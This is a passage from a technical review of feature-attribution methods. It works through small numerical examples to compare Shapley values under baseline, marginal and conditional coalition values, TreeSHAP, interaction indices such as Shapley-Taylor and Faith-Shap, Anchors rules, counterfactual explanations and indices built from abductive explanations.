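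You et al. suggest treating larger attention blocks as single units when passing relevance back. The relevance scores would then no longer depend on how the network arranges its calculations inside a block, but they would still depend on where the block boundaries are drawn.

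## Shapley values computed from different coalition values

If the coalition values come only from the model's outputs, Shapley values depend on what replaces the absent features but not on how a network is wired. The Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, consistency and symmetry for any coalition values v. A user who takes these properties as guarantees about the model f itself can be misled, because v may also reflect the data or the structure of a tree.

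### Three ways to remove a feature

Baseline coalition values, used in most of the examples so far, take the values of absent features from a single reference input. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the baseline can be chosen to suit the reader of the explanation. If a rejected loan applicant can't change their age, setting the baseline age to the applicant's own age gives age an attribution of zero, so only features the applicant can change receive credit.

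Marginal coalition values fill in the absent features from examples X drawn at random from the data, and average the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S; X_N∖S)] − E[f(X)].

The borrowed values need not fit the values of the features that are present. Conditional coalition values avoid such mismatches by averaging only over examples that agree with the input on S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)].

Suppose that each feature of the example model is 0 or 1 equally often, feature 1 is independent of the others, and features 2 and 3 are always equal. The Shapley values at (1,1,1) are then as follows.

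| Coalition values | Output with no features present | Shapley values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0 | (3, 2, 1) | 6 |
| Marginal | 1.75 | (2.25, 1.375, 0.625) | 4.25 |
| Conditional | 1.75 | (2.58, 0.83, 0.83) | 4.25 |

The marginal and conditional rows differ because features 2 and 3 are always equal. When features 1 and 3 are present, the marginal version averages the outputs for x2 = 0 and x2 = 1, which are 1 and 6, and gets 3.5. The conditional version uses only x2 = 1, the value that matches x3, and gets 6. Because features 2 and 3 carry the same information, they receive the same conditional attribution, even though the model treats them differently.

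Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the marginal and conditional versions coincide when all features are independent. They also warn against creating that independence artificially by drawing each absent feature from a different example. Suppose the model is x1·x2 and the two features are always equal, both 1 in half the examples and both 0 in the rest. The average output is 0.5 in the data but 0.25 when the features are drawn separately, so the Shapley values at input (1,1) sum to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

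A method's definition and its software can also use different coalition values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values, but their regression algorithm, KernelSHAP, assumes independent features and in effect estimates marginal values.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

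Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, x and y, and the model f = y². The input is (5,5), and ε is a very small probability.

| Probability | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

As ε shrinks, the average output approaches 2.5. The only example with x = 5 is the input itself, so learning x reveals that the output is 25, as does learning y. The conditional coalition values are therefore 22.5 for x alone, for y alone, and for both together. Each feature gets half the credit, 11.25, even though x does not appear in the formula. With marginal values or any single baseline, x gets 0.

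The attributions here satisfy every axiom about v. A null feature must get zero, but x isn't null in this v because it adds 22.5 to the value of the empty set. The attributions violate the corresponding statement about f, that a feature the model never uses gets zero. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor checking a model for fairness might see the credit given to x and wrongly conclude that the model's output responds to it.

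They found the same problem in a linear model that predicted diabetes progression from ten features, using data on 442 patients. The fitting procedure had set seven coefficients to zero, yet conditional Shapley values computed from the training data gave all seven unused features some credit, while Baseline Shapley gave them none.

Sparse data causes part of the trouble. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, knowing any one measurement singles out that patient and reveals the prediction. All features then get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would have this effect on every patient. One can instead average over patients with similar measurements, but the attributions then depend on how similar the measurements have to be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got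 different attributions, and found no clear way to choose a tolerance.

They also report a failure of linearity, but it arises because the list of features changes between models. They treat y² as a model of y alone and x as a model of x alone, so y gets 22.5 from the first and 0 from the second. But in the sum y² + x, y gets 13.25. If both models are explained over both features, y gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The choice of feature list matters for tree ensembles because each tree may use only some of the features.

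Correlation can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In another of their examples, the model is 100·x + y and the inputs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) occur equally often. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x = 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but y's conditional attribution falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so the average output is higher when y = 0 than when y = 1.

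### A stronger effect and a smaller attribution

Sundararajan and Najmi's version of strong monotonicity, which is stated in terms of derivatives, can fail even when features are independent. They compare the models √x + y and x + y at input (2,2), where x and y are independent, x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and y is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The second model's output rises at least twice as fast with x everywhere in this range, yet x's attribution is about 0.032 in the first model and 0 in the second.

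Comparing the input with each possible value of x separately shows why.

| Value of x compared with 2 | √x + y | x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.318 | −1 |
| Average | 0.032 | 0 |

Each comparison is at least as large in magnitude in the steeper model, as the derivative condition requires. But some comparisons are positive and others negative, and in the steeper model they cancel exactly. This cancellation can happen when averaging over data, but not with a single baseline. Because the features are independent, marginal values fail in the same way as conditional ones.

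Consistency as Lundberg and Lee defined it still holds. The marginal contribution of x to v falls from 0.032 to 0 whether or not y is present, so the definition allows x's attribution to fall too. But a developer who had made the model more sensitive to x could take the zero attribution to mean that x no longer mattered.

### Two trees, one function

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the version of TreeSHAP that uses only the tree and its training counts, computes coalition values by running the input down the tree. At a split on a present feature, it follows the input's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. It then computes exact Shapley values from these coalition values, but the coalition values can depend on the order of the splits.

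The earlier risk model outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training data contain ten patients: four with both symptoms, four with neither, one with only a fever and one with only a cough. The average output is then 32. Two trees that compute this function give different results for a patient with both symptoms.

| Coalition values | Output knowing only fever | Output knowing only cough | Attributions (fever, cough) |
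|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on fever first | 64 | 40 | (36, 12) |
| Tree that splits on cough first | 40 | 64 | (12, 36) |
| Conditional, either tree | 64 | 64 | (24, 24) |
| Marginal, either tree | 40 | 40 | (24, 24) |

In the fever-first tree, if only the fever is known, the algorithm follows the fever branch, where four of the five patients also have a cough, so the average is 0.8·80 = 64. If only the cough is known, the average is 40, because the algorithm weights the first split by the half of all patients who have a fever and doesn't account for fever being more likely in patients with a cough. The algorithm therefore conditions on a known feature only at splits below that feature's own split. In the cough-first tree, the two values are swapped.

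In the example from Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 paper, the four combinations of symptoms were equally common, so the shares were the same on every branch and both trees gave (30, 30). The difference here arises because the symptoms are correlated.

It can also produce a violation of consistency. Suppose a cough now adds 10 to the score. As in the earlier example, training then splits on cough first, and the attributions become (12, 41). If the original tree split on fever first, fever's attribution falls from 36 to 12, yet the new term doesn't lower any of fever's marginal contributions, measured with either conditional or marginal values.

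Lundberg and colleagues' claim that Tree SHAP is consistent therefore holds only for coalition values taken from the tree itself. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg told them by email that the method implicitly assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". Two trees can imply different distributions even if they were trained on the same patients and always make the same predictions. The interventional version of Tree SHAP avoids this by using marginal values, which depend only on the model's outputs and the data. It gives (24, 24) for both trees.

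### The case for conditional values

The credit that conditional values give to unused features can be an advantage. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and colleagues' view that a feature's influence includes the information about it that other features carry. In redlining, for example, a lender uses neighbourhood as a substitute for race, so a model can treat racial groups differently without receiving race as an input. If an auditor includes race among the features to be explained, conditional values can give it credit, while marginal values must give it zero.

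Another argument against marginal values is that they depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a third feature that is always the product of the other two. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, then x3 must be 2, but marginal values keep the first two and fill in x3 from other examples. The model never saw such combinations in training, so its outputs for them may not be sensible. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

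Suppose that x and y are always equal and have a mean of 0. The models x and 3·x − 2·y agree on every input that can occur. At x = y = 1, the marginal Shapley values are (1, 0) for the first model and (3, −2) for the second, while the conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for both. Someone who cares only about the predictions that real people receive has good reason to want the same explanation for both models, but an engineer checking the formula, or an auditor checking whether it refers to a forbidden feature, needs to see how the models differ.

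Conditional values are harder to estimate. With d features, an exact calculation requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, for each of the 2^d possible sets of present features. The results also depend on which features the analyst lists, as Kumar and colleagues show by adding an exact copy of a feature.

For example, let A and B be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the model be 6·A·B. At input (1,1), knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing both raises it to 6, so each gets 3. If the analyst adds a copy of B as a third feature, A gets 4, and B and its copy get 1 each. The copy adds no information, but it makes A more likely to come after B or its copy in the ordering, and so to get credit for the interaction. Two auditors who agree about the model and the data could therefore report different amounts for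 B if only one of them includes the copy.

### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors object that SHAP scores can rank features in the wrong order even when calculated exactly. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a regression tree with two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
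| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At input (1,1), the output is 1. As long as x1 stays at 1, changing x2 does not affect the output, but changing x1 alone moves it to 1.5. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2.

The average output is 0.75. Knowing only x1 raises it to 1, knowing only x2 raises it to 1.25, and knowing both gives 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, for an average of 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second.

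Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, show that this gap can be arbitrarily large. Replacing the two outputs for x1 = 0 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α leaves feature 1 with a score of 0 and gives feature 2 a score of α. Outputs far from the input being explained can therefore determine the ranking. To answer the objection that such trees are artificial, they also give a regression model with a continuous range of outputs, for which the scores are 0 and 0.5.

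Létoffé and colleagues take their standard of relevance from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features such that fixing them guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and none can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no such set. In the example, fixing x1 = 1 is enough, so feature 2 is irrelevant. For numerical outputs, the definition also needs a tolerance for how much the prediction can change. They specify 0.5, but by their own definition 1.5 would then count as unchanged, so fixing x2 = 1 would also be enough and feature 2 would be relevant. A tolerance of 0.25 makes feature 2 irrelevant, as they intended.

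Their view of the cause has changed. The preprint *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". By 2024, Létoffé and colleagues blamed only the choice of coalition values. They proposed setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the regression tree, v is then 1 for every set containing feature 1 and 0 for the others, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). They prove that with this v, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

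The new scores add up to 1, so they no longer divide the prediction among the features. If the example model's features can only be 0 or 1, all three must be fixed to guarantee an output of 6, so each gets 1/3, even though their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1. With a tolerance of 3, fixing features 1 and 2 is enough, and the scores become (1/2, 1/2, 0). The scores measure how much each feature helps to guarantee the prediction, not how much it contributes to the prediction's size.

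Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the new scores are NP-hard to compute for certain Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores take only polynomial time. To reduce the computation, they suggest running the SHAP software on a modified model that outputs 1 when the original model's prediction matches its prediction for the input being explained, and 0 otherwise. They tried this on six small decision trees from their earlier counterexamples. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified version never did. These trees came from work designed to expose the problem, so the 43 cases don't indicate how common it is elsewhere. The modification doesn't guarantee correct rankings either, because models with yes-or-no outputs can have the same fault.

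For larger models, Marques-Silva and colleagues check the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. They compare the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower data to 0.00 on handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests, but the comparison assumes that their own ranking is correct. A set of features passes their check if no sampled input has the same values for those features but a different prediction. With 784 pixels per digit and about 2,900 samples, a few pixels might pass only because the sample contains no counterexample.

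### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that the zero for feature 1 is correct for v, because the change in expected output from learning x1 averages to zero over the two orders. The critics want to know which features guarantee the prediction, which is a different question, and Shapley's axioms don't require the two answers to agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) conceded that a critic could point to other definitions of Shapley values for models, and *Null importance* (2026) argues that what a zero means depends entirely on v.

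But switching to a baseline doesn't answer the criticism. Létoffé and colleagues give a model that outputs 1 if x1 = 1 and 2·x2 otherwise. At input (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 2 and v(12) = 1, so feature 1 again gets a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 gets 1.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that some researchers recommend having domain experts check SHAP's results or adding further interpretation. That may catch an implausible ranking, but an expert on diabetes can't tell from the scores alone that two contributions of opposite sign have cancelled. Reporting the separate marginal contributions would reveal the cancellation, at least for small models. The criticism is therefore valid against reading a SHAP score of zero as "this feature doesn't matter".

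### Every attribution that adds up is a Shapley value

If the choice of v is free, any locally accurate attribution can be presented as a Shapley value. Given the attributions φi, define

v*(S) = Σ φi, summed over the features in S.

Adding feature i to any set then raises v* by φi. This marginal contribution is the same in every order, so its average over all orders, the Shapley value, is also φi. Local accuracy ensures that v* of all the features equals the prediction minus the baseline output.

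Adding features in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 gives the example model attributions of (1, 2, 3). These are the Shapley values of a game in which features 1 and 3 together are worth 4, although the model outputs only 1 when just those two are present. This game is the additive explanation g without its constant φ0, so calling the attributions its Shapley values doesn't show how well g describes the model.

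Under the same construction, no method can fail the test of consistency. If each model's coalition values come from its own attributions, feature i's marginal contributions are at least as large in the second model as in the first exactly when its attribution is. The claim that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency would then be true only because every locally accurate method would count as based on Shapley values.

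Calling a method "non-Shapley" therefore requires fixing v by a rule that does not use the attributions and applies to both models being compared. In the earlier fever and cough example, the decision-path method lowered cough's attribution when the model gave cough more weight. In the game built from those attributions, cough's marginal contributions fall by the same amount, so the method does not violate consistency. If v is instead the average output for matching patients, cough's marginal contributions rise, and the method violates consistency.

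## Explanations that are not one number per feature

Lundberg and Lee's theorem covers only additive explanations, which assign each feature one number, φi. Local accuracy and consistency are conditions on these numbers, so neither applies as written to other forms of explanation. Interaction indices, which score groups of features as well as single ones, can satisfy modified versions of both properties. Rules and counterfactual explanations do not divide the prediction among the features, so they offer different guarantees.

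### The Shapley-Taylor index

The model 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 has the same Shapley values at (1,1,1) as the example model, (3, 2, 1). Yet removing feature 1 lowers the output from 6 to 3 in this model and from 6 to 0 in the example model. Scores for pairs of features can express the difference. An explanation with pair scores has the form

g(z) = φ0 + Σ φi·zi + Σ φij·zi·zj,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. More generally, an interaction index of order k scores every set of up to k features.

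The usual measure of how features i and j interact, when the features in a set T are already present, is

δij(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

This is the change in i's marginal contribution when j joins T. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, built an index from it. At order 2, each single feature scores v(i), its marginal contribution to the empty set. Each pair scores the average of δij(T) over all orders of the features, where T contains the features that come before both i and j. Grouping the orders gives

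φij = (2/M) · Σ δij(T) / C(M − 1, |T|),

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain neither i nor j.

With three features, the feature outside the pair comes before both members of the pair in a third of the orders. The pair's interaction when that feature is present therefore has a weight of 1/3, and the interaction when it is absent has a weight of 2/3.

| Pair | δ without the third feature | δ with the third feature | Pair score |
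|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The single features score 1, 0 and 0, so the total is 1 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Splitting each pair's score equally between its two features gives the Shapley values. Feature 1, for example, gets 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. Only 1 of those 3 units is feature 1's own effect, and all the credit of features 2 and 3 comes from interactions. In the additive model, the single features score 3, 2 and 1, and every pair scores 0.

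Order-2 scores still lose information. They split the 3 units of the three-way product equally among the pairs, so features 2 and 3 have a pair score of 1 even though v(23) = 0. The model x1 + 3·x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3 has exactly the same scores. At order 3, the scores are the example model's coefficients, 1, 2 and 3, so no information is lost. But a full explanation of a model with 20 features would have more than a million scores, compared with 210 at order 2.

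### Faith-Shap and the modified properties

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the regression that produces Shapley values by adding the pair terms to the fitted model. It keeps the Shapley kernel as the weights. For the example model, this gives a different answer from the Shapley-Taylor index.

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
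| Shapley value, pairs set to 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 2.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.75 |

Faith-Shap fits the coalition values best. Its squared errors over the six intermediate sets add up to 1.5, compared with 3 for Shapley-Taylor and 31 for the Shapley values alone.

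Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both satisfy interaction efficiency, which means the scores of all sets add up to v(all features). Both also satisfy interaction symmetry, but the definitions differ. Tsai and colleagues require two interchangeable features to get the same score alone and the same score when paired with any third feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues require that relabelling the features relabels the scores, which is the counterpart of anonymity.

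Tsai and colleagues point out that these conditions no longer determine a single answer, even with linearity and a zero score for null features added. The rules behind the first three rows of the table each satisfy all four conditions. To get a unique index, Dhamdhere and colleagues add an "interaction distribution" axiom, under which a product of several features contributes nothing to the score of any smaller set below the top order. Tsai and colleagues instead require the scores to be the best fit under some weighting of the sets.

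In *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) also adapt consistency to groups of features by extending Young's condition. If a group's interaction is at least as large in one model as in another whichever other features are present, and larger in at least one case, then its score must be larger in that model. They prove that the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages the interactions with equal weights, satisfies this condition. However, its scores don't add up to the prediction.

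Lundberg and Lee required only that the score not fall. The Shapley-Taylor index also meets this requirement, because its weights are fixed and non-negative. Faith-Shap does not. Raising the example model's last coefficient from 3 to 6 lowers none of feature 1's marginal contributions, but feature 1's single score falls from 0.5 to 0. Faith-Shap's better fit therefore comes with a loss of consistency. Young's uniqueness result does not carry over to these versions of the properties, since both Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley value with all pairs set to 0 satisfy them.

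Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor measures a single feature's effect only when no others are present. In one of their examples, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two, and a team of s people earns s minus 0.2 for each pair of members. A team of five earns 3, but the full team earns 11 − 0.2·55 = 0. All the Shapley-Taylor scores are 0, while Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair. The objection is fair, though the ordinary Shapley values are also 0 here, since any symmetric rule that gives one score per person and sums to the full team's earnings must give everyone 0.

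Faith-Shap gives features 2 and 3 negative scores, even though they never lower the example model's output. An older approach has the same problem. It starts with the Shapley interaction index, which gives the pairs 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, on top of Shapley values that already add up to 6. It then subtracts half of each pair score from both features in the pair, which restores the total and, for this model, gives the Faith-Shap scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the subtraction using x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3. They give the resulting single-feature scores as 1 − c/3, but the correct figure is 1 − c/6, so the scores turn negative when c exceeds 6, not 3.

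### Using interaction scores

Interaction scores have the same problems as the coalition values used to compute them. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the Shapley-Taylor index gives zero to features the model doesn't use if the coalition values are marginal, but not if they are conditional.

The other obstacle is computation time. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the exact formula for Faith-Shap needs the model's output for every set of features, and proposes a compressed representation to speed up the rest of the calculation. Software is less of a problem than it was. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) describes the shapiq library, which implements the main Shapley interaction indices for any model, with approximations for large problems and an exact algorithm for tree ensembles.

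Oh also points out that a pair score doesn't show how two features interact. In x1 + x2 − x1·x2 at input (1,1) with baseline (0,0), either feature alone is enough to produce the output, and the pair scores −1. The pair also scores −1 in x1·x2 at input (1,0) with baseline (0,1), where changing feature 1 alone would raise the output to 1, but feature 2's value keeps it at 0. The single-feature scores do differ between the cases. They are (1, 1) in the first and (1, 0) in the second.

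Oh's own method compares a feature's effect by itself with its effect when the other features have their actual values, then labels the feature as, for example, amplified, redundant or gated (switched off by another feature). On eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. The labels depend on a threshold for the smallest effect that counts, so I'd treat those percentages as rough. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. Dedicated interaction indices were slightly more accurate at detecting interactions, and Oh doesn't claim to outperform them. Oh also found that Shapley interaction values could produce the same labels about as reliably.

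### Rules and sufficient sets

Marques-Silva and colleagues distinguish feature attribution from feature selection, which explains a prediction with a set of features that acts as a rule for it. The best-known example is Anchors, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who had earlier developed LIME. *Anchors* gives the rule that if a review contains "not" and "bad", a sentiment model will almost always call it positive. LIME might give "not" a positive weight in such a review, and a reader could wrongly expect the same effect in "not good".

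A rule A is an anchor for input x if x satisfies it and

P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ,

where z is a randomly altered version of the input. This probability is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Because the algorithm estimates precision from samples, the guarantee itself holds only with a chosen probability, 1 − δ. Among rules that qualify, the method prefers the one with the highest coverage, the share of altered inputs to which the rule applies.

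Suppose the example model classifies a patient as high-risk if its output is at least 3, and each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1,1,1), the rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. The rule "x1 = 1" has a coverage of 1/2, but its precision is only 1/2, so it isn't an anchor.

An abductive explanation must guarantee the prediction, and here the only one is {1, 2}. The anchors method can give a different explanation. If feature 2 equals 1 for 96% of patients, the rule "x1 = 1" has a precision of 0.96 and becomes an anchor, with higher coverage than the two-feature rule. But it isn't an abductive explanation, because a patient with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 is low-risk.

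Neither case has a total to divide. The explanation {1, 2} lists features 1 and 2 without assigning them amounts, so local accuracy and consistency are undefined for it, not violated. Giving each listed feature a 1 and checking the sum would test scores that aren't part of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey accordingly leave rule-based and counterfactual explanations out of their survey of additive attribution.

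The idea behind symmetry still applies. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, each forms an abductive explanation by itself. A program that reports only one of them treats interchangeable features differently.

In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and with less effort using anchors than using linear explanations. The rules can also expose unfairness, as with one anchor for a model of rearrest after prison that included being male and black. The Alan Turing Institute warns that Anchors has to sort continuous features into bins, needs many samples, and may find no rule if the required precision is too strict. Abductive explanations avoid sampling error, but finding them is intractable for most common types of model and often requires a logic solver.

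### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the prediction. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lending model that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. The model rejects a 30-year-old applicant who wants to buy a car and has a credit score of 650 and a balance of 20,000. Raising either the credit score to 750 or the balance to 60,000 would get the loan approved.

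These are alternatives, not shares of the refusal, so again there is nothing to add up. The model's decision is guaranteed to be different at the altered input, and anyone with access to the model can check this by running it. However, the applicant may not be able to make the change.

Marques-Silva and colleagues define a logical version, the contrastive explanation, as a minimal set of features where changing only those features can change the prediction. In the high-risk example, {1} and {2} are both contrastive explanations, because changing either feature to 0 makes the patient low-risk.

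### Turning sufficient sets back into scores

A loan applicant is 30, wants the loan for education, and has a credit score of 750 and a bank balance of 60,000. The approval has three abductive explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. A long list of explanations can overwhelm a reader, so Biradar and colleagues summarize them in three ways, each giving one score per feature. The Holler-Packel index counts the explanations that contain the feature. The Deegan-Packel index adds up 1/|S| over those explanations, where |S| is the number of features in explanation S. The Responsibility index takes only the largest 1/|S|.

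| Score | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value of sufficiency | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1 |

The last row is the alternative that Létoffé and colleagues proposed, in which a set of features has a coalition value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise.

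Biradar and colleagues' three indices satisfy symmetry, meaning that relabelling the features relabels the scores in the same way, and give zero to any feature that appears in no abductive explanation. They also satisfy versions of monotonicity. Under Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel, a feature's score doesn't fall in a second model if the feature has all the same explanations there, and possibly more. Under Responsibility, a feature's score depends only on the size of its smallest explanation and doesn't fall if that explanation gets no larger.

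None of the three indices satisfies local accuracy in general. The Deegan-Packel scores add up to the number of explanations, and the Holler-Packel scores add up to the total number of times that features appear in them. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies a particular set of properties, but one of the properties for Holler-Packel requires the scores to add up to the sum of the Holler-Packel scores, so it is defined using the index it helps to single out.

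Dividing the Deegan-Packel scores by 3 would make them add up to 1, but it would break monotonicity. If the lender also approved anyone with a guarantor, and this applicant had one, there would be four explanations. The credit score's share would fall from 1/3 to 1/4, although it would still appear in the same single explanation.

Biradar and colleagues report that their scores exposed biases that SHAP and LIME missed. The scores can still rank features poorly. Holler-Packel ranks age the same as the credit score, although only the credit score is enough for approval on its own. Responsibility gives a feature 1/2 if the smallest explanation containing it has two features, regardless of how many such pairs it appears in. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) gives further examples in which Holler-Packel and Responsibility rank features unsatisfactorily. It reports that such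 examples were harder to construct for Deegan-Packel, though that index lacks other properties described in the paper as relevant.

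## Choosing a method

The methods differ a lot even on the small example model, f = x1 + 2·x1·x2 + 3·x1·x2·x3 at input (1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros. The correct total is 6 for every row except the decision path, where the total is measured from the average output instead.

| Method | Attributions | Sum | Local accuracy | Consistency | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (3, 2, 1) | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
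| Fixed order 1, 2, 3 | (1, 2, 3) | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Asymmetric Shapley, feature 1 first | (1, 3.5, 1.5) | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Owen value, features 1 and 2 grouped | (2.75, 1.75, 1.5) | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Khmelnitskaya's non-linear rule | (1, 2.31, 2.69) | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley value plus constants | (8, −3, 1) | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Harsanyi allocation outside the Weber set | (3, 3, 0) | 6 | yes | no | no |
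| Integrated Gradients | (3, 2, 1) | 6 | yes | no | no |
| Deep SHAP, x1 and x2 multiplied first | (2.75, 1.75, 1.5) | 6 | yes | no | no |
| Decision path | (1.375, 1.75, 1.5) | 4.625 | yes | no | no |
| Equal splitting | (2, 2, 2) | 6 | yes | no | yes |
| Half Shapley, half equal splitting | (2.5, 2, 1.5) | 6 | yes | no | yes |
| Solidarity value | (2.39, 1.97, 1.64) | 6 | yes | no | yes |
| Rescaled Banzhaf value | (3.14, 2.00, 0.86) | 6 | usually | no | yes |
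| Banzhaf value | (2.75, 1.75, 0.75) | 5.25 | no | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out | (6, 5, 3) | 14 | no | yes | yes |
| LIME, weight halved per missing feature | (3.67, 2.67, 1.33) | 7.67 | no | yes | yes |
| LIME, weight 3 on the full input, 1 elsewhere | (3.25, 2.25, 1.25) | 6.75 | no | no | yes |
| Derivative times input | (6, 5, 3) | 14 | no | no | no |

The decision-path row assumes that each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. The average output is then 1.375, which leaves 4.625 to explain. A tree that picks the best split each time tests the features in the order 1, 2, 3. The Shapley values for the same data are (2.125, 1.625, 0.875). DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation have no row because their attributions depend on which network computes f.

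Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value here but lacks two of its properties, so a single explanation can't reveal which properties a method has.

The choice of method matters most when features interact. For the additive model 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 with a baseline of zeros, nearly all these methods give (3, 2, 1). The exceptions are the rules that share credit equally or add constants, and the decision path, which uses a different baseline. A quick way to check whether the choice matters is to compare how much each feature adds to the output at the baseline with how much the output falls when that feature is removed from the full input. This takes 42 model outputs for 20 features. In the example model the results are (1, 0, 0) and (6, 5, 3), so the choice matters a great deal. Close agreement suggests that the choice matters little but doesn't prove it, because interactions can cancel.

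### When each property matters

Local accuracy matters when someone has to divide up or report a total. If a lender tells an applicant that their score is 60 points below average and lists the points due to each reason, those points should add up to 60. But a correct total is weak evidence that the division is sensible, since splitting the points equally among the features always gives a correct total too.

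Consistency matters when someone compares attributions across models or versions. If a feature's attribution falls after retraining, a consistent method guarantees that at least one of the feature's marginal contributions fell too. With the decision-path method, the fall may only mean that the feature moved up the tree. The guarantee holds only if the method fills in absent features the same way for both versions. Suppose a model outputs x1, the input is x1 = 1, and new reference data raise the average of x1 from 0.5 to 0.7. The attribution drops from 0.5 to 0.3 although the model hasn't changed.

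Symmetry matters unless there is a good reason to put one feature ahead of another, such as a clinic's usual sequence of tests. The order of columns in a spreadsheet is not a good reason.

Ranking features doesn't require any of the three properties. Banzhaf values, leave-one-out and LIME rank the example model's features in the same order as the Shapley value, and Kwon and Zou got better rankings by their own measure after giving up local accuracy. The properties also don't help much with predicting how the model will respond to a change in its input.

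### Predicting what the model will do

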